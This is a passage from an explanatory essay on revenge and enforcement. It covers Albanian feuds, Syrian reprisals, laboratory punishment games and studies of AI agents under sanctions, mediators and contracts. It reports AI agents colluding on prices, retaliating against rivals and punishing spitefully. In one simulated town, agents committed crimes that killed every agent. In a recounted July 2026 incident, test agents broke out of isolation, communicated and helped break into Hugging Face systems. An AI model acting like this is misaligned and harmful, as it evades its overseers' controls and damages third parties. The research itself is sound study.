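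The state has done little to help. A 2005 law provided for a council to coordinate work on feuds, but governments never issued the rules it needed to function. The ombudsman's *Special Report on Blood Feud Phenomenon* (2013) raised the issue again, and parliament passed a resolution in 2015. Later that year the ombudsman complained that the government had taken no concrete steps to carry it out. The prosecutors' praise of elders therefore partly reflects what the state has failed to provide. It is good evidence that elders can persuade families whom officials can't, but nobody has compared how often elders' settlements hold with how often other mediators' settlements do.

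### Syria after December 2024

Revenge took a different form in Syria after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In March 2025, fighters loyal to Assad attacked the new government's forces on the coast. Over the next few days, members of the government's forces and armed civilians killed large numbers of Alawites, Assad's religious minority. The United Nations Commission of Inquiry on Syria reported that about 1,400 people died, most of them civilians. Gunmen often asked people whether they were Alawite before taking the men away to kill them.

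Many of the attackers held all Alawites responsible for what Assad's government had done, although hatred of the minority and the chance to loot also played a part. An Albanian family can work out who owes blood to whom, and one household can forgive another. In Syria, no elder could accept payment or promise peace for everyone who had suffered under Assad, or answer for every Alawite. Some of the killers served the new state, so Alawites who needed protection had to seek it from a government whose forces had attacked them.

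## Laboratory experiments on private and central punishment

So much changed in Albania when communism fell that nobody can say how much of the killing came from the loss of an enforcer alone. In a laboratory, researchers can add or remove one rule and keep everything else the same. Many experiments use the public goods game, in which each player gains by keeping his own money, but all do better if everyone contributes to a common project.

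### One round of the game

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a typical version of the public goods game with punishment. Four people receive 20 tokens each and decide at the same time how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token given, while the group gets 1.6. The players then see what the others gave and can punish them. Each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the other player.

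Suppose A, B and C each contribute all 20 of their tokens and D contributes none. The project then holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24, so D has 44, including the 20 he kept. If the other three each assign D 3 points, they pay 3 tokens each and he loses 27.

| Outcome | A, B and C (each) | D | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Everyone contributes | 32 | 32 | 128 |
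| D contributes nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| D contributes nothing and the others punish him | 21 | 17 | 80 |

D would have earned more by contributing, which may persuade him to do so next time. But in this round the punishment cancels everything the group gained from the project. If D contributes from then on, the group earns 12 tokens more per round than before, so it needs three rounds to recover the 36 tokens it lost. A could also punish D alone with 9 points, but A would then end up with 15 tokens while B and C kept 24, so each contributor, like Ifugao kinsmen, would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

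### When the punished can hit back

Players in this version never learn who punished them. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players find out and retaliate. About a quarter of all punishments led to retaliation. Contributors became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than those that could not punish at all.

An earlier working paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), gives more detail. Students at Royal Holloway in London played ten rounds in groups of four. When the groups changed every round and nobody could punish, students gave an average of 3.6 tokens out of 20. The paper reports an average of 3.8 with punishment and counter-punishment, but its three session averages (6.8, 2.5 and 5.8) have a mean of 5.0. In a control session with punishment but no counter-punishment,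 the average was 10.4. In the final round, the averages were 3.1 with counter-punishment and 9.3 without it. Some of the difference may reflect who took part, because the twelve people in the control session were already giving 6.9 tokens when they could not punish.

Fifty-five percent of those who retaliated assigned exactly as many points as they had received, and only 13 percent assigned more. Most therefore stayed within a one-for-one cap even though no rule required it, and cooperation still declined. A cap limits the damage from each act of retaliation, but it doesn't protect people who punish wrongdoers on behalf of the group.

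In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had teams of three make punishment and counter-punishment decisions together and studied their conversations. The teams punished mainly out of emotion at others' low contributions and counter-punished mainly out of emotion at being punished. Punishment improved results only modestly, whether individuals or teams decided.

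Counter-punishment does not always ruin cooperation. Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) gave players fixed identities, so that each could follow what the others did over time. Contributions and earnings were higher when players could communicate, whether or not they could also counter-punish.

### Punishing people who cooperate

Some players punish those who gave as much as they did or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. They had 1,120 university students in sixteen cities play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in fixed groups. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

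| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In all sixteen cities, students punished people who gave less than they did, with fairly small differences between cities. The cities differed far more in antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of generous players. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities students punished generous players as harshly as stingy ones. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its students contributed (a correlation of −0.90). In five cities, the power to punish made no significant difference to contributions.

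Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players who had been punished in one round tended to inflict more antisocial punishment in the next. This effect was clear in seven cities and weaker or absent in the others. Players did not know who had punished them. The biggest contributors were the obvious suspects, but a player seeking revenge could easily punish the wrong person, as some avengers in a feud do.

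Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people trusted the police and courts less and tolerated tax evasion and fare dodging more. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that private sanctions work best alongside effective law enforcement, and that the damage from antisocial punishment gives modern societies a reason to leave punishment to the state. All the students played under the same rules, with no police in the game, so any influence of their countries' courts must have come through habits they brought with them, as with Restrepo's hockey players. But the comparison covers only fifteen countries, and causation could run the other way, since reliable courts may be easier to build where people are less inclined to take revenge.

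A working paper by the economist Ernst Fehr and a co-author provides more direct evidence about central punishment. Antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided whom to punish.

### Moving to a group with sanctions

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach asked in 2006 whether people would choose to live under sanctions if they could avoid them. Gürerk (2007) describes the experiment in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. The 84 participants played in populations of twelve. At the start of each of thirty rounds, they chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions.

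Only 37 percent chose the sanctioning group in the first round, and they earned less than the other group, 38 tokens against 44, because they punished each other so much. But from the fifth round, heavy contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders in the other group. By the last round, 93 percent had joined the sanctioning group, and its members were giving 19.4 of their 20 tokens.

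About 13 percent of the participants started this change by joining the sanctioning group at once, contributing at least 15 tokens and punishing people who gave little. Most latecomers copied them, and 63 percent of newcomers punished others as soon as they arrived. Punishers spent less and less because punishment was seldom needed. Towards the end, contributors who punished earned less than 2 percent below contributors who did not. In a follow-up experiment, Gürerk found that a group with punishment alone did just as well, while cooperation declined in a group that could only give rewards.

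Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The main results held in five of them. In Oxford only 64 percent chose the sanctioning group in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than people outside it. More than half the participants in every city chose sanctions from the start, without the initial reluctance seen in 2006.

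This is strong evidence that Europeans will accept punishment by their peers once they see that it is profitable. But the screen listed players in a new random order every round, so nobody could track a punisher between rounds and take revenge. The sanctioning group therefore avoided much of the danger that made Nikiforakis's players reluctant to punish.

### Paying for a police force

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, tested whether people would pay for a common power like the one Hobbes proposed when they could also punish offenders themselves. Forty people played in groups of five. In each round they could stay out and receive a guaranteed €0.40, or join a project and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided the money among everyone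 who joined.

Before seeing who had contributed, each player could pay €0.50 towards what the experimenters called a police force. This force fined every non-contributor €1 for each player who had paid. After seeing the contributions, players could also punish non-contributors themselves, paying €0.50 for each €1 fine.

For the first ten rounds, players made little use of either private punishment or the police. Then the experimenters changed the rules so that contributors who did not help to punish were fined as well. If four players paid for the police, the fifth saved €0.50 by not paying but lost €4. Over the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid for the police 87.5 percent of the time, and private punishment almost stopped.

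The police were expensive. Each player would earn €1.05 a round if everyone contributed and nobody paid for punishment, but only €0.55 if everyone also paid for the police, even with no offenders to fine. In separate groups that had only the police, the new rule reduced average earnings by about a third. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately gave their police a high fixed cost to match a mathematical model, so the size of this loss is weak evidence about the cost of real forces. The experiment still suggests why taxes for policing are compulsory. Players seldom paid for the police when they could refuse without penalty, and once most of them were paying, stopping would have cost a player more than continuing to pay.

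The fines were automatic, and no player could take revenge on the police. Human enforcers are more exposed to revenge. In *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions*, Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis (2014) found that many people retaliated even against an outsider who had punished them for selfishness. The threat of retaliation made outsiders much less willing to punish but did not make people more selfish.

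### Damages in place of retaliation

These games show whether people cooperate, but not whether victims lose interest in revenge when an institution deals with the wrong. Mittlaender and Buskens (2019), in *Retaliation, Remedies, and Contracts*, tested this more directly, with 160 participants in Utrecht. A buyer valued an item at 30 points and could buy it for 20 from a seller who could make it for 10, so each would gain 10 from the sale. In half the rounds, either the seller's costs then rose or another customer offered him more. If the seller refused to deliver, the buyer got nothing and could spend 2 points to take 10 from him. Partners were anonymous and changed every time, so retaliation could not bring the buyer any later benefit.

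In one version the two sides had no agreement, in another they had exchanged promises that nobody could enforce, and in a third they had a contract that let the buyer claim 10 points in damages, exactly what he would have gained from the sale. Buyers claimed the damages in 175 of 178 cases. The table shows how many buyers retaliated after a refusal, and gives earnings before any damages or retaliation.

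| What changed | Earnings if seller delivers (seller, buyer) | Earnings if seller refuses | No agreement | Promise only | Contract with damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer offers 25 | 10, 10 | 15, 0 | 31% | 58% | 12% |
| Another customer offers 35 | 10, 10 | 25, 0 | 30% | 49% | 23% |
| Costs rise to 35 | −15, 10 | 0, 0 | 21% | 17% | 20% |

When sellers broke a promise in order to make a bigger profit, about half the buyers retaliated. Damages reduced that share by more than half. They also gave sellers less reason to break an agreement. With a rival offer of 25, more than 80 percent of sellers broke an unenforceable promise, but only 28 percent broke a contract. These rates suggest that retaliation followed at least 46 percent of the promises and only about 3 percent of the contracts.

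Damages made no difference when the seller refused in order to avoid a large loss. In this case, broken promises provoked no more retaliation than refusals without any promise, so there was little extra anger for damages to remove. Mittlaender and Buskens conclude that buyers punished unfair gains rather than broken promises as such. They call retaliation against sellers avoiding large losses virtually non-existent, but about one buyer in five still retaliated. With a contract, these buyers had received everything the sale would have given them, while the seller had lost 10 points. Some may have wanted to punish the broken promise itself, and others may have liked hurting people.

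The damages both compensated the buyer and reduced the seller's advantage over him. After a rival offer of 35, for example, the seller ended with 15 instead of 25, and the buyer with 10 instead of nothing. The experiment can't separate the effect of this fairer division from the satisfaction of having a legal remedy. It also didn't test a court that punishes the offender and gives the victim no money, as English courts increasingly did with killers after the twelfth century. Unlike most real lawsuits, the remedy was free, immediate and certain.

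Mittlaender's *Retaliation, Remedies and Torts* applies the same idea to accidents. Economists usually judge liability rules by whether they make people careful enough. Mittlaender's model adds the victim's sense of grievance, which grows with the uncompensated loss and may lead to retaliation. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver who injures a cyclist owes nothing, so the cyclist is left with both the loss and the grievance. Under strict liability, the driver pays whether or not he was careful. The model predicts that strict liability will prevent more retaliation, and that a negligence rule will make people spend too much on avoiding accidents.

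Mittlaender reports laboratory evidence for these effects and for the assumption that losses make victims retaliate. The contract experiment supports that assumption less well, because buyers lost the same 10 points in every case but retaliated much more when the seller had profited. If that holds for accidents too, compensation should matter most to victims who think the injurer gained from taking the risk.

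### Small stakes, strangers and short games

Participants in the contract experiment earned about €12 each, and those at Royal Holloway about £18. Retaliating cost them a few coins, while an Ifugao avenger risked his life. People may therefore retaliate more readily in a laboratory than where it is dangerous. On the other hand, none of the participants had a relative's death to avenge, and a bereaved family may not accept the kind of compensation that satisfies a disappointed buyer.

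The players were also strangers who made their decisions in private. No family member reproached them for failing to take revenge, as a grandmother might in northern Albania, and none of the offender's relatives begged them to settle. They could not retaliate against an offender's relatives or, in the contract experiment, gain a reputation for vengefulness.

Ten rounds may be too few for punishment to repay its early costs. In Gürerk's experiment the sanctioning group earned less than the other at first and would have looked like a failure if the game had ended after three rounds. But a longer game also gives people more time to retaliate. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012) ran a thirty-round game, partly because evolutionary models suggested that punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings where people can avenge it, even in the long run. Nikiforakis's original game allowed only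 one act of retaliation before the round ended, whereas the Northumbrian feud lasted for generations.

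## How AI agents behave under sanctions, reputation, mediation and contracts

Researchers now run many of the same games with AI agents instead of students. Most of these agents use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which writes text in reply to a prompt. Another program sends the model a prompt with the rules and the results so far, collects its move, calculates everyone's earnings and sends the next prompt. The model usually has no information about earlier rounds except what is in its prompt. It may play against other models or against fixed strategies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses thirteen fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever.

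The wording of the prompt can determine how agents behave. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) told agents built on Google's Gemini to maximise their profit in the current round only, and the agents settled into the selfish outcome that game theory predicts. When the prompt covered ten rounds and explained how both sides could gain by bidding less, they cooperated. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation that includes hunting, the prompt included an instruction to start planning retaliation after waiting three time steps for a share of the catch. An agent that does so is following instructions, so its behaviour is not evidence of a vindictive disposition.

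An agent told to maximise its own points can't give up points for revenge without disobeying that instruction. Games with this instruction are therefore useful for studying how institutions affect calculating players, but they reveal little about whether the players are vindictive.

### Four institutions in CoopEval

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents this instruction and compared four kinds of institution. It tested six models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and older GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played one another in a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game (one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds) and the traveler's dilemma (two players each name a price, and the player with the lower price wins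 a bonus at the other's expense).

In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Sanctions, reputation, mediation and contracts change these incentives in different ways.

In the repeated game, each round has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates earns an average of 10 points. A player who defects from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 7.

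Under the reputation mechanism, players change partners every round but see what each new partner did recently. A fuller version also shows them how that partner's earlier partners behaved.

A delegated mediator is a program that acts for players who choose to hand it their decision, whereas an Ifugao go-between could only persuade. Suppose the program cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for anyone who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating.

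A contract moves points between players according to what they do. If a defector must pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1, less than the 2 earned by cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of nothing. This works like a compensation tariff that the players agree on beforehand and a program collects. In both the mediator and contract games, each agent proposed a design and the agents voted on which to use.

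The table gives average welfare on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the results when Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection, letting models with higher payoffs make up a growing share of the population over 1,000 steps. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Institution | Average welfare | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
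| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Delegated mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These differences are surprising because in theory all four institutions can work. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some other outcome to such an equilibrium, rational players can sustain that outcome with a mediator or contract. Repetition or the fuller reputation record also suffices if further rounds are likely enough. The proof relies on threats like grim trigger's, which are believable even if no player is vindictive. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect, so defecting is its own best reply.

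But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, and under reputation the agents mostly stayed close to it. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. This may not have been punishment, because defecting against a known defector also protects the player who does it, and the agents did not reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

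Selection raised welfare by replacing weak players rather than teaching them. With a mediator, GPT-4o scored only 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate. It sometimes identified delegating as the best option but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". As selection removed such models, cooperation became almost universal.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated selection without an institution. Three models wrote strategies for users with either selfish or public-spirited aims, and 512 simulated users then tended to copy more successful users. Selection had the reverse effect in larger groups, where the selfish strategies took over and welfare was low.

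CoopEval assumes that the mediator always does what it promised and that points owed under a contract are transferred automatically. An agent cannot keep points it owes, whereas Hrafnkel could ignore a court's judgment and stay on his farm. The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to perfect enforcement, but does not address who would provide it.

### Institutions in simulated markets

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a wider range of institutions in a more complicated setting. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one good, needed two others and traded by barter. An agent could accept a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. After round 50, the experimenters began adding simple programs that always cheated, and by the last fifty rounds there were sixteen of them. The table shows the average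 honest agent's earnings.

| Institution | Rounds 1–50, before the cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Cutting ties with cheats | 339 | 1,352 |
| Outside regulator | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 852 |
| Private punishment | 189 | 685 |

Agents with private punishment could spend 1 point to take 3 from anyone, without the target learning who did it. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to agents leaving the punishing to others. But a punishment that nobody uses takes no points from anyone, and even before any cheats arrived, these agents were earning about 40 percent less than agents that had only messages. They may have punished one another heavily, or the extra option may have disrupted trade in some other way.

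Contracts did best in CoopEval but did worse than messages alone in this market. CoopEval's agents voted on one contract for a simple game, whereas the market's agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each exchange. With contracts, they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. They also broke 21 percent of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6 points.

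Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. When they replaced the simple cheats with cheats directed by a language model, the most naive version raised honest agents' earnings by 14 percent and the most damaging one lowered them by 13 percent. Gaps of that size are weak evidence. The mediator's 29 percent lead over messages alone is more convincing, especially because mediators also did well in CoopEval.

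An outside regulator had a clearer effect in *Institutional AI* (2026), which concerns sellers who can raise prices by jointly limiting supply. On a scale where higher scores mean more severe collusion, language-model sellers averaged 3.1 with no governance, 3.0 with only written rules, and 1.8 under a regulator that could warn, fine or suspend them. The regulator had to fine many sellers before collusion fell. It issued 427 fines over 90 runs, and 81 of the runs involved at least one warning or penalty.

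### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment, in which players choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents running the same model played fifteen rounds. Members of the sanctioning group could spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. The prompt explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

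The table shows some of the results. The last two models are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The human figure for choosing sanctions comes from the end of the original experiment.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
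| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |

People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. This is partly because some models had nobody to punish, since no agent running Llama, DeepSeek or GPT-4o ever gave 5 tokens or fewer. But o1-mini's agents gave that little 69 percent of the time and still rewarded more than they punished. Punishment also leaves the group with fewer tokens, since every punishment point destroys 4, while two agents who reward each other lose nothing.

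Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. In CoopEval, however, newer models defected with or without reasoning. The instructions given to models probably matter as well. GPT-4o, which never made very low contributions in the sanctions experiment, contributed nothing about 80 percent of the time in CoopEval's public goods game, where it was told to maximise its own points. The games also differed in other ways, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap.

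### Do agents retaliate?

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran Herrmann's public goods game with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. "Level-k" refers to how many steps ahead a player reasons about what others will do. In the human data Teo uses for comparison, the power to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. With the models, it lowered them at every size, by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens. At three of the six sizes, the agents who contributed most received the most punishment.

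There was almost no sign of revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo takes this to mean that the models do not retaliate, but the experiment gave them little chance to. Punishers were anonymous, and the prompt that asked agents whom to punish listed only the current round's contributions, so agents did not know that anyone had punished them.

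The program that read the agents' answers also recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number. Teo acknowledges that this makes punishment look rarer than it was, but thinks it hardly affects the correlations. Random false zeros, however, would pull a correlation towards zero. Qwen 2.5 is an old family of small models, so the results are weak evidence about stronger ones.

AI agents can be ready to retaliate without showing it in ordinary play. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that when AI sellers keep prices high, their prices alone cannot show whether they would punish a rival who undercut them, so an experimenter has to test how they respond to undercutting.

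Yao and colleagues staged a betrayal of this kind. Two Gemini agents each chose a quantity to sell, and each earned its quantity times the price, which was 15 minus their combined quantity. If both sell 5, the selfish equilibrium, they earn 25 each. If both sell only 3.75, they earn 28.1 each. The agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. The experimenters then raised one agent's quantity to 5.625, and the other agent returned to 5. When the experimenters lowered the first agent's quantity to 2.5, the other agent returned to 3.75.

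The agent gave up almost nothing by retaliating. Against an opponent selling 5.625, it would have earned 21.1 by staying at 3.75, 21.9 by selling 5, and 22.0 by selling about 4.7, the most profitable reply. Choosing 5 over 4.7 reduced its own earnings by about 0.1 and its opponent's by 1.8. This may have been a mild punishment, or the agent may have gone back to the quantity at which the game began. In the study's other game, the prompt told agents to punish an opponent who exploited them. If the agents in the betrayal test had a similar instruction, the retaliation was partly a response to the prompt.

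Yao and colleagues found that agents stopped punishing in the last round of the game, reasoning that punishment could no longer affect anyone's behaviour. This suggests that they had punished to influence others rather than for revenge, which would not have required a future benefit.

Other evidence on forgiveness is mixed. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier work, including a study by Fontana and colleagues, for the view that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, among both language models and people. Tewolde and colleagues cite Fontana for the finding that older models were unusually forgiving and slow to retaliate compared with people.

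Models will sometimes pay to punish a wrong done to somebody else. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) had GPT-4o agents watch a player keep all of $10 that he could have shared. Each agent could pay $2 to take $6 from him, and all of them did when they had no further instructions about their character. When the researchers gave the agents varied personalities, some stopped punishing. Fewer punished when they knew that nobody would find out, but a substantial number still did. Those agents had nothing to gain, so this is the best evidence in this section that a model can punish for the sake of punishing. But the agents were bystanders rather than victims, and the researchers wanted them to imitate people in a well-known experiment, which GPT-4o may have learned about in training.

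### Escalation without revenge

AI agents can fight without having anything to avenge. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) put them in a security dilemma, in which each side may attack because it fears that the other will. In one condition 65 percent of games ended in conflict, and when the agents knew which round would be the last, every game did. War often began early, and many agents justified a first strike as a precaution, which is closer to what Hobbes called distrust than to vengeance.

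*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran the longest simulation, with ten agents in a virtual town for fifteen days. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the agents could commit all three. An agent could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the others.

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rose steadily throughout | 10 |
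| GPT-5-mini | Few | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Rose rapidly until all had died, within four days | 0 |
| All four models together | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 3 |

Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and saw the same broad pattern. They found that agents running the same model behaved differently in the mixed town, so a model's conduct on its own does not reliably predict how it will treat others. But the crime figures count every completed punch, theft and arson regardless of motive, so a high total does not show that the agents were feuding.

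Real agents can also do damage when there is no dispute. Willis and colleagues mention AI programs that accidentally knocked small websites offline by collecting training data too aggressively.

None of these experiments shows that current agents will accept a loss to take revenge that can't benefit them. They don't rule it out either, because agents in most of the experiments had a reason not to take revenge or too little information to do so. A better test could repeat Mittlaender and Buskens's contract experiment with agents that aren't told to maximise their points. Comparing agents that can claim damages with agents that can't would show whether a legal remedy reduces any revenge they take.

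## Whether a shared enforcement institution would make vindictive AI agents unnecessary

Someone who sends an AI agent to trade with strangers might prefer a vindictive one, because others will hesitate to cheat an agent that retaliates even when retaliating hurts its own interests. Training could also produce such agents without anyone asking for them, as Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. If other agents give way to the ones they fear, the feared agents score better, and training reinforces whatever made them frightening. An institution that punished cheating would remove much of this advantage, but only where it could catch offenders.

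### When a penalty can replace revenge

If an agent can gain g by wronging another, and an institution imposes a penalty F with probability p, the agent expects no net gain when pF ≥ g. If g is 10 and F is 40, p must be at least 0.25, so an institution that punishes one such wrong in four deters the agent even if no victim would ever retaliate.

If the institution punishes fewer wrongs than that, the threat of retaliation has to make up the difference.

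| Chance of punishment (p) | Expected penalty | Expected retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

Where the institution does not reach, p is zero and a vindictive disposition keeps its whole deterrent value.

The institution can also punish private retaliation, as King Edmund punished avengers who attacked a killer's disowned relatives. Within the institution's reach, a vindictive agent then faces penalties, but only when it actually retaliates. Suppose that one dealing in twenty there still leads it to retaliate, and that each retaliation costs it 20, mostly in fines. Vindictiveness then costs it an average of 1 per dealing. Outside the institution's reach, suppose that others always cheat a harmless agent, costing it 10, and never cheat a vindictive one. Being vindictive then saves the agent more than it costs if more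 than one dealing in eleven takes place outside. Doubling the cost of retaliation raises that threshold only to one in six. These invented figures illustrate how a small gap in enforcement could keep vindictive agents in use.

An AI agent might avoid the fines by retaliating only where it has nobody to complain to. People find this hard. Restrepo's hockey players, for example, kept to a local code of retaliation after moving away. A program could do it more easily than people, provided it could tell whether the institution covered a given dealing. It would then be harmless in dealings the institution covered but remain as dangerous as before in all others.

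Fines for self-help also assume that agents care what retaliation costs them. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four models, each acting as a bystander who saw one player divide 30 points with another. The bystander could give up between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. All four models punished unfair divisions more often than people did, and they were generally less sensitive to how many points they had to give up. Even a split of 16 to 14 led them to punish. Asking the models to report their emotions made them punish more. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and the points were of no use to them outside the game. But if newer agents behave the same way, moderate fines may not stop them from retaliating.

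An institution might reduce the demand for revenge simply by announcing who was in the wrong. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), a public reprimand of the wrongdoers restored a betrayed agent's loyalty to its group better than an apology or the return of its points.

### What an enforcer needs

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing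 such models without adequate safeguards.

The state sued the company because AI agents are not legal persons, and it did so four months after the break-in. To punish agents directly, an enforcer would have to know which agent had acted and be able to find it again. The agent would need something to lose, such as a deposit or access to a marketplace. The enforcer would also have to act before the agent had moved the money or spread the damage, and be able to cut the agent off even if its owner objected. Icelandic courts could usually identify a killer but could not make him obey, whereas an enforcer among AI agents might be able to shut down any of them but not know which one to punish.

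A shared enforcement institution would also depend on someone reporting the wrong. Posner observed that human victims who want revenge do this without payment. An agent with no such desire has little reason to report a loss it can't recover, unless its owner has told it to or the institution pays compensation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents could report one another, but warns that they could also flood the system with false reports.

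### Copies, new identities and owners

A penalty can't cost an offender more than escaping it would. If an agent can abandon its identity and start again for 5, it will never pay a fine of 40. It then profits from a wrong that gains it 10, even if the enforcer catches it every time. One remedy is to make every agent deposit 40 before it may trade. This would shut out owners who couldn't afford the deposit, unless an insurer stood surety for them, as a killer's relatives did in Anglo-Saxon England.

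Copying an AI agent makes it unclear who owes the penalty. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market in which sixteen suppliers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software carried out 64 tasks. They ran it under three sets of rules, which gave the copies different duties even though the technical record was the same each time.

| Legal treatment of a copy | Who has the duty to perform a task | Possible difficulty for an enforcer |
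|---|---|---|
| New independent supplier | The supplier that takes the task | The copy does not answer for the original's debts |
| Licensed software | A temporary program with no account | The program disappears, leaving nothing to seize |
| Successor to the original | The original and its copies together | The copy inherits commitments but no money |

The simulation never tested the rules on a broken promise, because every task succeeded. Gurney and Morstatter leave open when a copy should inherit its original's liabilities.

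Törnberg concludes that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations, because agents are easy to copy and replace. Courts have begun to take this view. In a 2024 Canadian case that Blycha and colleagues cite, Air Canada lost after arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Making owners pay resembles collective liability, but an owner has more control over an agent than kin had over a relative, since the owner can rewrite the agent's instructions or turn it off. Even so, the threat of a fine works only if the owner can foresee what the agent will do and is able to pay. If the same flaw leads 1,000 copies to commit the same wrong, fines of 40 each come to 40,000, which may be more than the owner has.

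### What exists and who would control it

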